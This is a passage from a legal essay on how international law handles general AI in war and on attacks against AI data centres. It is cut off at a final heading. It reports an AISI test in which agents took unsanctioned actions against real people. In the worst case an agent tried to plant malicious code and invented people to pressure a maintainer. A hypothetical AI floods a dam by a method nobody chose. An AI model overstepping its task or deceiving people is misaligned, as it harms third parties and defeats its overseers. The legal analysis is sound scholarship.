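The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules in articles it finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then end the breach and make full reparation, which for the drowned villagers mostly means paying their families. The articles do not require a guilty mind, although the obligation itself might.

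Attribution looks like the weak point, because the articles cover the conduct of organs, persons and groups, and A's system is none of these. An army is an organ of the state, so what it does in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if its members exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A would therefore be responsible for a massacre by its soldiers even if headquarters had forbidden it. Private people's conduct counts as A's mainly when they act on A's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applies that test strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for the Nicaraguan contras' violations, although it had funded, trained and equipped them, because it had not controlled the operations in question.

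A is responsible for the flood under the rule on organs, because A's officers set the goal, supplied the network access and left the system running, and all of this was conduct of A's army. If the system is an object, it does not matter whether it disobeyed. Even if it were treated as a member of the army, A would still be responsible under the rule on exceeding authority.

A system that runs on A's servers with A's passwords is not an outside group like the contras, who were people with their own leaders, who could answer for what they did. A's lawyers would rather make that comparison and argue that no officer controlled the operation against the dam. Lewis and Sweeney worry that an AI's conduct might not be attributable without a human link. That worry is more serious for a system that has run for years and outlasted the officers who launched it. Even then, someone in A's army could switch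 it off, and failing to do so is also A's conduct.

The rule on direction and control matters more if a private contractor runs the system from its own offices. A would clearly be responsible for the flood if it had told the contractor to attack the dam. If A had given only a broad goal, B would have to show that A directed or controlled the operation. Under the Commission's commentary, when people under a state's control exceed their instructions, the test is whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Flooding a road looks incidental to a mission of stopping ammunition. Stealing money from B's banks to buy more computing power would be much harder to classify.

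### The UK incident of 2026

A British government test produced a mild peacetime version of this problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). In July 2026 it set several AI models a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

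Nobody had told the agent either to deceive anyone or not to. AISI attributes its behaviour to an attempt to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route, but agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Attribution would be fairly easy here because AISI's staff work for the British state and chose to run the test. It makes no difference that private companies built the models or that the agents went beyond their task. Breach would be much harder to prove, because the attempt failed and Britain holds that international law has no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. In the dam case, the breach is easier to identify because IHL has detailed rules on attacks.

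The incident also shows where human fault can lie when nobody chose the harmful act. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, so its staff noticed the problem through general security monitoring. An army that now gives a similar agent similar access will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

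### How careful a state has to be

Attribution does not settle whether A broke a rule. Many international obligations do not specify how hard a state must try to comply, so A might argue that it took every reasonable step and the system opened the dam anyway. Law professor Ashley Deeks examines this defence in a 2025 article in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. Her article is about state-owned systems that wrongly start a use of force, and she works through three scenarios with armed autonomous underwater vehicles.

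| Scenario | What happens | Result if the law requires reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | A's vehicles mistake two of B's warships, which are passing lawfully, for an imminent attack and sink them | A may have broken no rule if its testing was reasonable and the mistake was honest |
| Poisoned system | B corrupts A's system, which then fires on a cruise ship and a naval centre belonging to a third state, C | A is probably responsible if its tests should have caught the corruption, but may have a defence if B struck after testing. B may be responsible too |
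| Competitive systems | A's vehicles use sonar, B's jam it, A's fire warning shots and B's sink them | Both states probably acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen the escalation |

Deeks finds very little law on the question and offers only tentative conclusions. The UN Charter could be read to make a state responsible for every mistaken use of force. But when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it used force because of a factual mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a state can violate the ban on force without intending to.

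Deeks concludes that a state must act in good faith and reasonably, judged objectively on what it knew at the time, and should have to prove that it did. A thorough weapons review is part of the evidence. Deeks would also expect a state to demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have its own hackers attack the system, and test it against rival systems. If governments think this is more than reasonableness requires, Deeks would have them adopt a higher standard called "abundance of caution". Under that standard, A would probably be responsible in the flawed scenario as well, because better testing should have found the fault.

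This standard needs some adjustment for general AI, because A cannot test every way the system might stop ammunition. A's testers would probably never have thought of the dam, but they could have foreseen that a capable system with a difficult goal would try something unexpected. Reasonable care therefore depends less on predicting the system's methods than on limiting what it can access. A's officers could have given it access only to the railway network.

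### Individual criminal responsibility

To convict one of A's officers of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove that the officer committed, ordered or assisted an act defined as a war crime, that it was connected to the armed conflict, and that the officer had the required state of mind. General AI mainly makes the last element harder to prove. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. The officer must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A's officer wanted to stop some trucks and did not know about the dam.

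The officer may have known that the system could do something terrible and gone ahead anyway. That is recklessness, which is generally not enough to convict under the Court's statute. Other courts have been stricter, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians could be war crimes. The verdict might therefore depend on which court tried the officer.

Some cases remain simple. An officer who uses the system to kill villagers on purpose is as guilty as one who uses artillery. An officer who sees the system opening a dam's gates, could close them and chooses not to also risks serious criminal liability. If A relaunches the system unchanged the following week and it opens another dam, the officer can no longer plead ignorance. The difficult case is the first flood, which nobody expected.

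Civil law can impose liability without proof of intent. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) uses the example of defamation, where an American public figure has to prove "actual malice", a state of mind that nobody can show in a language model. It proposes holding the people and organisations behind the AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. This works well for compensation but is less attractive for war crimes, because a conviction marks someone as a war criminal and can bring decades in prison. National military law can deal with carelessness through lesser offences, such as negligent dereliction of duty in American military law.

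### Command responsibility

A commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes without ordering them. The prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates. The International Criminal Court's statute is somewhat stricter on military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

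The doctrine is hard to apply to the dam because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. If no person committed one, A's commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Calling the system a subordinate would not solve this, since the system would have to be capable of committing a crime, and no criminal court could try it.

Effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish, is easier to establish than it seems. A commander who can cut off a system's network access has more control over it than over a platoon in the next valley. Knowledge is harder to establish. The system may have recorded its plan for the dam among forty thousand other steps, where the commander could have read it but realistically never would. A court would have to decide whether information that nobody has time to read gives a commander reason to know.

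*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a post published by the Lieber Institute, argues that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement, but that commanders remain responsible for their operations. This is right as a description of military duty, but a commander can be responsible in this sense, and lose their job over it, without meeting the conditions for a conviction.

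### The school in Minab

Fault can be hard to trace even when people make the decisions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In May the head of US Central Command said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by mid-September the US government had neither published them nor directly accepted blame (The New Indian Express, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

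In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that American forces had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. It held that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). This finding does not mean that anyone set out to kill children. President Trump, who first blamed Iran, said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

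The cause is still disputed. The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. American officials who spoke to the press gave more weight to an old entry that listed the site as a military facility. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

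The role of AI is also unsettled. Central Command used Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. Officials said that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but its text also lists staffing cuts and old imagery.

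If these reports are accurate, several people each had part of the information. The analyst had noticed the school but did not choose targets. Staff at Central Command relied on a check that Maven's maker says it never promised, and whoever approved the strike may have seen a target file that looked current. The UN mission could find that the United States as a whole was reckless, but a criminal court would have to find that an individual was. A general AI might have done better, since it could have searched the unconnected system and found the 2019 note. But it might also have replaced several of the people investigators can now question.

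### Is there a responsibility gap?

Critics of military AI often argue that it creates a responsibility gap, where nobody can properly answer for serious harm. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* objects that an AI system cannot appear in court or explain its reasoning, and that an officer who approves its targets cannot inspect the basis for its recommendations. The US military claimed to have hit a thousand targets in Iran in 24 hours, and the article argues that people cannot properly check that many strikes in a day.

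The usual answer is that the state remains liable. In talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), governments agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Dustin Lewis (2020) counts this among the few points of consensus in those talks. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that people who see AI as an agent will blame it and let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". Their argument rests partly on the disputable claim that language models only imitate judgement. The legal conclusion does not depend on that claim, because a leader who hands a decision to a brilliant adviser is still responsible for doing so.

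Responsible Statecraft's own example also weakens the case for a gap. Israel's Lavender system listed targets in Gaza. Officers reportedly approved them within seconds and had permission to kill up to twenty civilians for each junior Hamas member it flagged. If that is accurate, people set the limit on civilian deaths and decided how little time to spend on each target. Prosecutors could try to identify them without understanding the software.

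The gap is therefore small for states but real for individuals, particularly when a system finds a harmful method that nobody chose. Part of the gap for individuals is acceptable, because criminal law already leaves honest accidents unpunished, and convicting an officer who took every sensible precaution would only create a scapegoat. State responsibility is harder to enforce than to establish. Even if A is clearly liable for the dam, it may face no consequences, because the International Court of Justice can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and A holds most of the evidence.

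### Strict liability, records and command duties

Strict liability would make A pay for the flood no matter how careful it had been. B's villagers would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine, and A would still have a financial reason to take care. Deeks reports that Crootof and another scholar, Ronen, have proposed versions of strict liability for serious violations of IHL, but that states have not adopted it.

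The main problem is that strict liability for AI alone could discourage A from using the safer option. If A had to compensate for every unlawful death involving AI but only for unreasonable mistakes by humans, it might pay less by working without AI, even if its commanders killed fewer civilians with AI advice. Applying the same rule to both would remove this distortion, but governments would probably resist that even more. Under a more modest version, A would compensate the victims without admitting a breach. Deeks notes that a state may already owe such compensation after a reasonable mistake, although lawyers disagree.

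Keeping records is easier and helps with all three routes. A would log the goal its officers set, the access they granted, the version of the model, the system's actions and any human approvals. Such records let AISI review all 122 runs and identify 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI also contacted the people affected and planned an outside review by METR. After Minab, by contrast, the American military investigated itself and kept the results secret. Armies would therefore need a duty to show their records to someone else, as well as to keep them. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on those for air accidents. Armies will object that the records reveal how they choose targets, so an inspector might have to read them in secret and publish only conclusions.

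Wider command duties would address the lack of a human subordinate. A could make it an offence for a commander to deploy a general AI without first limiting its targets and network access, assigning a supervisor and making sure the supervisor can stop it. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the commander neglected these steps and that harm followed. A can do this in its own military code without waiting for other states. The officer who gave the system access to every network in B and went to bed would be guilty of this offence but not of a war crime, and the sentence should reflect that.

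The duty should cover only what each person can control. If A's defence ministry had delivered the system with unrestricted access switched on and no way to narrow it, the officials who approved that design would deserve more blame than the officer on the night shift.

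## When may a state attack another's AI infrastructure?

Two years before the war over the bridge, State A and State B are at peace. A's intelligence agencies report that a company in B will probably finish a general AI within eighteen months, well ahead of anyone in A. Some of A's ministers want to bomb the data centre where the company is training its model. Others would rather corrupt the training data or steal the finished system. IHL does not protect the data centre yet, because there is no armed conflict, so what A may lawfully do depends on the law on the resort to force and on other peacetime rules.

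### Self-defence and the Caroline test

Bombing the data centre would fall under the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even though a private company owns the building, because the building is on B's territory. Unless the Security Council authorises the attack, A's only realistic justification is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article 51 would also require A to report its action to the Council immediately.

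The International Court of Justice treats an armed attack as a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects (Roscini, 2026, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*). The United States counts any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. A would fail both tests because a company that trains a model is not using force against anyone.

A could instead argue that it is preventing a future attack. Lawyers usually begin this discussion with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the boat. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

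Many scholars conclude that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, though others dispute that customary law allows even this. Roscini would interpret imminence very strictly, requiring that the attack be unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time to try anything except force. If state B's warships have sailed with orders to shell state A's coast at dawn, A can arguably sink them at midnight. If B has only started building the ships, A cannot bomb the shipyard, even if it is convinced that B will be dangerous in five years. Any force A uses must also be necessary, with no reasonable alternative, and proportionate to the purpose of defending itself.

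### A rival's general AI as a threat

A's lawyers might try a looser theory of imminence. *Israel's Rising Lion* (Davit Khachatryan, Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) contrasts two theories. Under the first, an attack is imminent when the enemy's preparations are advanced and observable. Under the second, it is imminent when the enemy has the capability to attack and has irrevocably decided to do so at some point. Supporters of the second theory often add that the victim may act in the "last possible window of opportunity", even if the attack is years away.

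Khachatryan applies this to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, which aimed to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Even under the looser theory, Israel needed evidence that Iran's leaders were committed to a nuclear attack and that the attack could not be stopped later or by peaceful means. Khachatryan found no public evidence of either and concluded that the strikes were unlawful. The United States, Australia, Germany and France nevertheless expressed some support for Israel's right to defend itself, without explaining the legal basis. If governments keep responding this way, the law could gradually become more permissive.

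A's case against B's data centre is weaker than Israel's. A nuclear warhead has one main use, whereas B's company may intend to sell its model to hospitals and accountants. The lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Jensen considered a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* and concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A would also struggle to say when its last window for action would close. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that AGI might emerge gradually, without any clear moment that outsiders could observe.

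A's fear may still be reasonable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a country that alone has AGI and sets the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists to work on weapons and cyberattacks. That country might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. The worst outcome for a nuclear-armed rival would be an AI that could disable its arsenal, leaving it unable to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that this is possible, because submarines are hard to find and nuclear weapons are not networked. If nuclear deterrence survives, they expect the loser of the race to have less power abroad but still be able to defend its own territory.

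The legal answer would change if B moved from building the system to using it. Suppose A intercepts an order from B's government telling the finished AI to disable A's air defences at 4 a.m., and B's bombers are already taking off. The attack is now imminent, and the computers running the AI are an obvious target. A would still have to consider whether cutting the data centre's power would be as effective as destroying it.

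Under the Charter, the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack, which gives states a lawful way to deal with more distant dangers. But the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, are permanent members and could veto any resolution against their own projects.

### The case for acting on AI forecasts

Grimal and Pollard argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) that advanced AI should change the imminence requirement. They would let an AI authorise self-defence against a grave threat that is not yet imminent, though they acknowledge that current law generally forbids this. They object that a state that has to wait until it suffers losses may be able to do little more than retaliate.

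Grimal and Pollard imagine a system in 2021 that predicts a threat for 2029. At present, a lawyer would ask whether force is necessary in 2021, and the answer would almost certainly be no, because eight years remain to try something else. Grimal and Pollard would instead have the system calculate every move up to 2029 and apply the necessity test to the situation at that point. If force would be the last resort in 2029, the state could act in 2021. The system would also have to consider the aftermath of the fighting, and could act only if acting early would probably cause less harm. They compare it to a chess engine, which can calculate from the opening to the endgame and may choose moves that no human understands.

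The proposal is mainly concerned with influence campaigns, such as propaganda that destabilises a hostile government. States already use propaganda against distant rivals, and the law on the use of force doesn't cover most of it. This focus makes the proposal sound less radical than it is, because the same reasoning would allow one state to bomb another's data centre.

Unlike in chess, where both players see the whole board and the rules never change, A's system would have to predict the decisions of people in B who may not have taken office yet. Even a good forecaster would raise many false alarms, because most disputes never lead to war. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 disputes, ten of which would end in an armed attack. If it identifies nine of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it will raise about fifty false alarms. States that attacked on every warning would start about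 fifty unnecessary wars to prevent nine attacks.

Early warning also gives a state more time to try alternatives to force. If A knows in 2021 what B might do in 2029, it has eight years to negotiate, build defences or find allies, and its system could help with all of these. Forecasting therefore makes a strike in 2021 harder to justify. Grimal and Pollard could reply that the system has already checked the alternatives and found that they fail, but nobody outside A could verify this without access to A's intelligence and model. B's system might also predict A's attack and recommend that B strike even sooner.

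Roscini accepts that AI may help to identify incoming attacks but thinks necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code. A general AI would not need them written as code, but its reasoning would still be hard to check. A reasonable compromise would be to use AI to detect an attack that is already close, where radar or satellite images can confirm the warning, and leave the imminence requirement unchanged.

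### Proposals for deterring or stopping a rival

Some strategists expect states to attack AI projects whether or not the law allows it. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their prediction that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles to stop a rival from developing such a system alone, because they will fear for their survival if it does.

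Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage easy enough that this deterrence already exists. To keep it stable, they suggest that states clearly communicate how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. The last two measures are lawful and could save lives. Communicating escalation plans is legally riskier, because Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that declaring readiness to use force is unlawful if using it would be. Ordinary deterrence can avoid this problem because a state may threaten to defend itself if attacked, but that justification does not cover a threat to bomb a rival for training a model.

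*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how likely such attacks are. It assesses three scenarios using a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war, and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. A preventive attack appears relatively more likely from a state that wants to keep its monopoly on AGI than from one that wants to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The more likely attack is also harder to justify in law, because if A already had the only general AI, it could hardly claim that bombing B's unfinished project was a last resort.

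CNAS published its report on 27 August 2026, and it attracted attention for going further than RAND. Its nine recommendations do not include a strike, although news outlets ran headlines in early September saying that its author, the former White House official Jacob Stokes, wanted Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres. The closest recommendation is for the US government to run an exercise exploring when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is for it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first.

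The headlines had some basis, since Stokes discusses attacks on data centres, including preventive ones, and told an online event that agencies should assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). But Stokes also called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in French in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The report itself expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. An exercise of this kind does not violate the Charter, and it could be useful if lawyers take part and the players have to say what an armed attack by China would look like.

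*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) suggests making the country's AI industry more resilient so that it can survive a rival's progress or hostility. This also matters legally, because the more A can do to withstand B's general AI, the harder it is for A to argue that only force will protect it.

### Cyber sabotage and theft

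Sabotage attracts governments partly because it may provoke less retaliation, an argument Stokes makes about cyberattacks on AGI projects (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The legality of sabotage depends mostly on the damage it does. If A hacks the data centre's cooling system and thousands of processors burn, the result resembles a bombing, so the hack is probably a use of force. Many lawyers say the same of Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has formally taken that position. An agent who entered the building and set fire to it would also be using force.

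A could instead use data poisoning, secretly altering the data on which B's company trains its model so that the model performs badly. Corn and Jensen think this is unlikely to be a use of force, in which case A would not need to claim self-defence. Deleting the finished model is harder to classify, because it breaks no machinery but could waste a year of work and billions of dollars. The Dutch government has said that a cyber operation with very serious financial effects might count as force, but states have not agreed on this.

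An operation that does not amount to force can still break the rule against intervention. That rule forbids one state from coercing another on matters that international law leaves each state free to decide, such as economic policy. Corn and Jensen give more weight to the result A intends than to the corruption of the data. A probably coerces B if it poisons the data to force B's government to give up its AI programme. They believe A could design a limited operation that only slows the programme and does not break the rule. This distinction seems fragile, because the operation is meant to deprive B of a technology it has chosen to develop.

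States also disagree about sovereignty. France and the Netherlands, unlike Britain, recognise a separate rule that protects it in cyberspace. On their view, secretly damaging a model on B's servers could be unlawful even without coercion. A could not justify the operation as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another stop breaking the law, because B has broken no law by letting a company do research.

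Corn and Jensen point to a long history of peacetime sabotage. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour that were bound for the Allies. In the 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that reportedly led to a pipeline disaster. These cases show that governments find sabotage useful, but they are weak evidence that it is lawful, because governments usually hide it and the German attack came decades before the UN Charter.

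Theft is the least restricted of A's options. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, and copying a model leaves B with the original. The method may still be unlawful. Agents who break into a building in B violate its territorial sovereignty, and B can prosecute them under its laws. States can also promise not to steal from each other, as the United States and China did in 2015 when they agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. A government that stole an AI for its army could argue that this promise did not apply.

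According to The Star, Stokes argues that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing AGI from China. This argument is stronger politically than legally. The alleged theft could justify a countermeasure only if it broke an international rule. Even then, the United States could respond only to make China stop or repair the damage, and stealing something more valuable may do neither.

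### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Once two states are at war, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to data centres as it does to bridges. The first major test came on 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war against Iran began, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Fires broke out, the power failed, and firefighting caused further damage. A third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that landed nearby.

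*Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strikes, reports that people in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps and that services there were still disrupted on 11 March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later published a list of dozens of other facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*).

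A data centre qualifies as a military objective mainly through its present or intended use. A centre that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it will usually offer a definite advantage. A centre that stores personnel files on park rangers does not qualify, even if the army employs them. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, or the attacker needs good evidence that it will, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not by themselves make its data centres military objectives.

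Iran could point to circumstantial evidence that the US military was using the data centres it hit. The military uses Amazon's cloud services, and during the war it reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code, which presumably ran on Amazon's computers somewhere. Armies also like to keep computing close to the fighting, because data takes time to travel. But American rules generally require contractors to store military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless they get special authorisation. Just Security found no public information that any army was using the centres Iran hit.

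Iranian state television said that the attacks were meant to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting enemy forces. If that was the real reason, the strikes were unlawful, because an attacker has to identify a military objective before firing at it. According to the analysis, it is more likely that Iran suspected military use. On the prevailing view, a commander in doubt must treat the building as civilian. An attacker needs more than suspicion but less than complete certainty, and how much certainty it needs depends partly on what civilians would lose if it is wrong. The public facts do not settle whether Iran broke the law, but they make a legal defence difficult unless Iran had intelligence that it has not released.

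### Training centres and copies of a model

The future-use criterion matters more for general AI than for ordinary cloud storage. Suppose that, during the war over the bridge, B's company is still training its model and B's army plans to use it next spring. The US military's manual does not require an object's contribution to military action to be direct or proximate, but a study group of the International Law Association wants a close connection between the object and the fighting. A has a plausible case on the American view if it has seen the army's contract and deployment plan, but almost no case on either view if it only assumes that any army would want such a model.

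Past military use does not make the centre a lawful target. If it trained B's targeting AI last year but now serves only hospitals, A may not destroy it as punishment. Destroying it also would not stop the copies of that AI already running elsewhere.

Copies also reduce what A can gain from attacking a centre that B's army is using. Just Security argues that destroying one of several centres that hold the same data still brings a definite military advantage, though a smaller one. The same should apply to an AI system: if B can restart its planning system at another site in twenty minutes, the attack interrupts B's planning only for that long. A would gain much more if the first site had the only processors powerful enough to run the system. A therefore needs to know how quickly B could restart the system elsewhere, which is harder to find out than how long engineers would take to repair a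 bridge.

### Hospitals and banks in the same building

Suppose state A confirms that state B's army runs its air-defence AI in a data centre that also hosts the records of three hospitals and the payment system of a large bank. The whole building is a military objective, but lawyers disagree about how to treat the civilian servers inside it. The United States and Israel hold that A can ignore damage to them, at least if no weapon could destroy the military servers alone. The ICRC and many others say A should include them in the proportionality assessment and look for ways to spare them.

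The difference is smaller than it seems, because both views count people. A must include the technicians on the night shift, the families next door, and foreseeable indirect deaths. If losing the records would probably cause six patients to die from the wrong treatment, those deaths count even though the patients are far from the explosion.

The bank is a harder case. Inconvenience does not count, so A can disregard customers who cannot check their balances. But if the payment system stays down for two weeks and people fall ill because they cannot buy food or insulin, their illness counts, provided A could have foreseen it. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a service can count as harm when nobody is physically hurt. They also disagree about whether data is an object, which would determine whether erasing a million medical records counts in itself.

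These disagreements will matter more if a general AI runs much of a country's civilian life. A strike could interrupt the work of a million people without injuring any of them, and under the narrow view none of that disruption would count. A government whose own country relies heavily on AI may come to regret supporting that view internationally.

A also has to consider less destructive methods. It might hack the accounts of B's army to lock it out, or strike only the hall that contains the military servers. Under the ICRC's approach, A must choose such a method if it is feasible and would achieve the same military result. Under the American view, A must look for alternatives only to protect people and property outside the target.

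The indirect effects are hard to foresee because cloud companies seldom reveal which customers use which data centre. But A cannot rely on ignorance that it could easily have avoided. Reports of earlier outages may show which hospitals stopped working when the same data centre failed, and A's own general AI could search for those reports in minutes.

B, as the defender, must take precautions too, and Just Security describes several ways to do so. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centres that the Pentagon can place away from civilian systems. If B cannot separate its military computing from everything else, it can at least keep it away from health and banking data. General AI makes separation easier in one respect, because B can run one copy of a model for the army and another for the hospitals, though B would still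 need two sets of expensive processors. If B fails to separate military from civilian computing, A must still count the civilian harm.

### Countries that host another state's AI

The data centre that runs B's military AI may be in State C, which is not at war with anyone. Companies build AI data centres abroad for cheap power or to be near their customers, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly take an interest in them. An attack on the centre would be a use of force against C, whatever its owner's nationality. A would therefore need a legal justification for using force against C, and the centre would also have to be a military objective.

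The Gulf strikes do not show what that justification would be. Iran also bombarded targets in the UAE and Bahrain that were not American military facilities, which put it in an armed conflict with both countries. IHL therefore governed the strikes. Just Security did not consider whether Iran had any right to use force against the two states. Hosting a commercial data centre is not an armed attack on Iran, so Amazon's presence alone would not have given Iran that right.

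In wars between states, the traditional law of neutrality forbids the parties to fight on neutral territory and forbids neutrals to let them use it as a base. Two rules in the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land warfare might apply to AI. A neutral state must not allow a warring party to set up its own military communications station on neutral soil. But it does not have to stop that party from using telegraph and telephone lines that are open to the public, as long as it treats both sides equally.

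B's army might rent computing power in C on the same terms as any other customer. This resembles using a public telegraph, and C could argue that it need not intervene. If B installs its own locked servers in C to direct the air war, that looks much more like a military station. The telegraph comparison is imperfect because a general AI might write orders as well as transmit them. No treaty specifies whether running an attack-planning system in C counts as using C as a base.

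C may also not know what is happening. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit, which had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Neutrality law may not have applied to that conflict, since it governs wars between states, but the case still shows that a country can host another's military data without its government deciding to. It would be harsh to treat such a government as having joined the war.

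If C knowingly lets B use its territory in breach of neutrality, A should first ask C to end that use. C could order the company to close B's account, which is quicker and safer than a missile strike. Many military lawyers accept that A may take limited action itself if C is unwilling or unable to act. It is less clear whether that action may include force, because some states deny that a host's failure to act can override Article 2(4). A's case would be strongest if B's system in C were directing an attack at that moment and C had refused to disconnect it.

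### What the law allows, forbids and leaves open

The table shows the most likely answers for A under current law. In the wartime column, A and B are already fighting, and A must also follow the rules on proportionality and precautions wherever they apply.

| A's action | In peacetime | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing B's data centre | Unlawful unless the Security Council authorises it or B's armed attack has begun; disputed if an attack is only imminent | Lawful if the centre is a military objective |
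| Hacking that destroys equipment | Probably the same as bombing | The same as bombing |
| Poisoning data or deleting a model | Unsettled; probably not force, but possibly unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty | Lawful against military systems; unsettled for civilian data |
| Copying a model | No general ban, though the method may be unlawful | Lawful, though B may prosecute a captured spy |
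| Attacking a centre in neutral State C | Unlawful without a separate justification against C | Usually unlawful; unsettled if C knowingly lets B's army use it |

The law on data poisoning may stay uncertain, because governments that want to sabotage their rivals have a reason to keep the rules vague. But the same vagueness would leave those governments with little legal basis to object if a rival poisoned the models in their own hospitals.

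## Do states need a new treaty, and could they agree on one?

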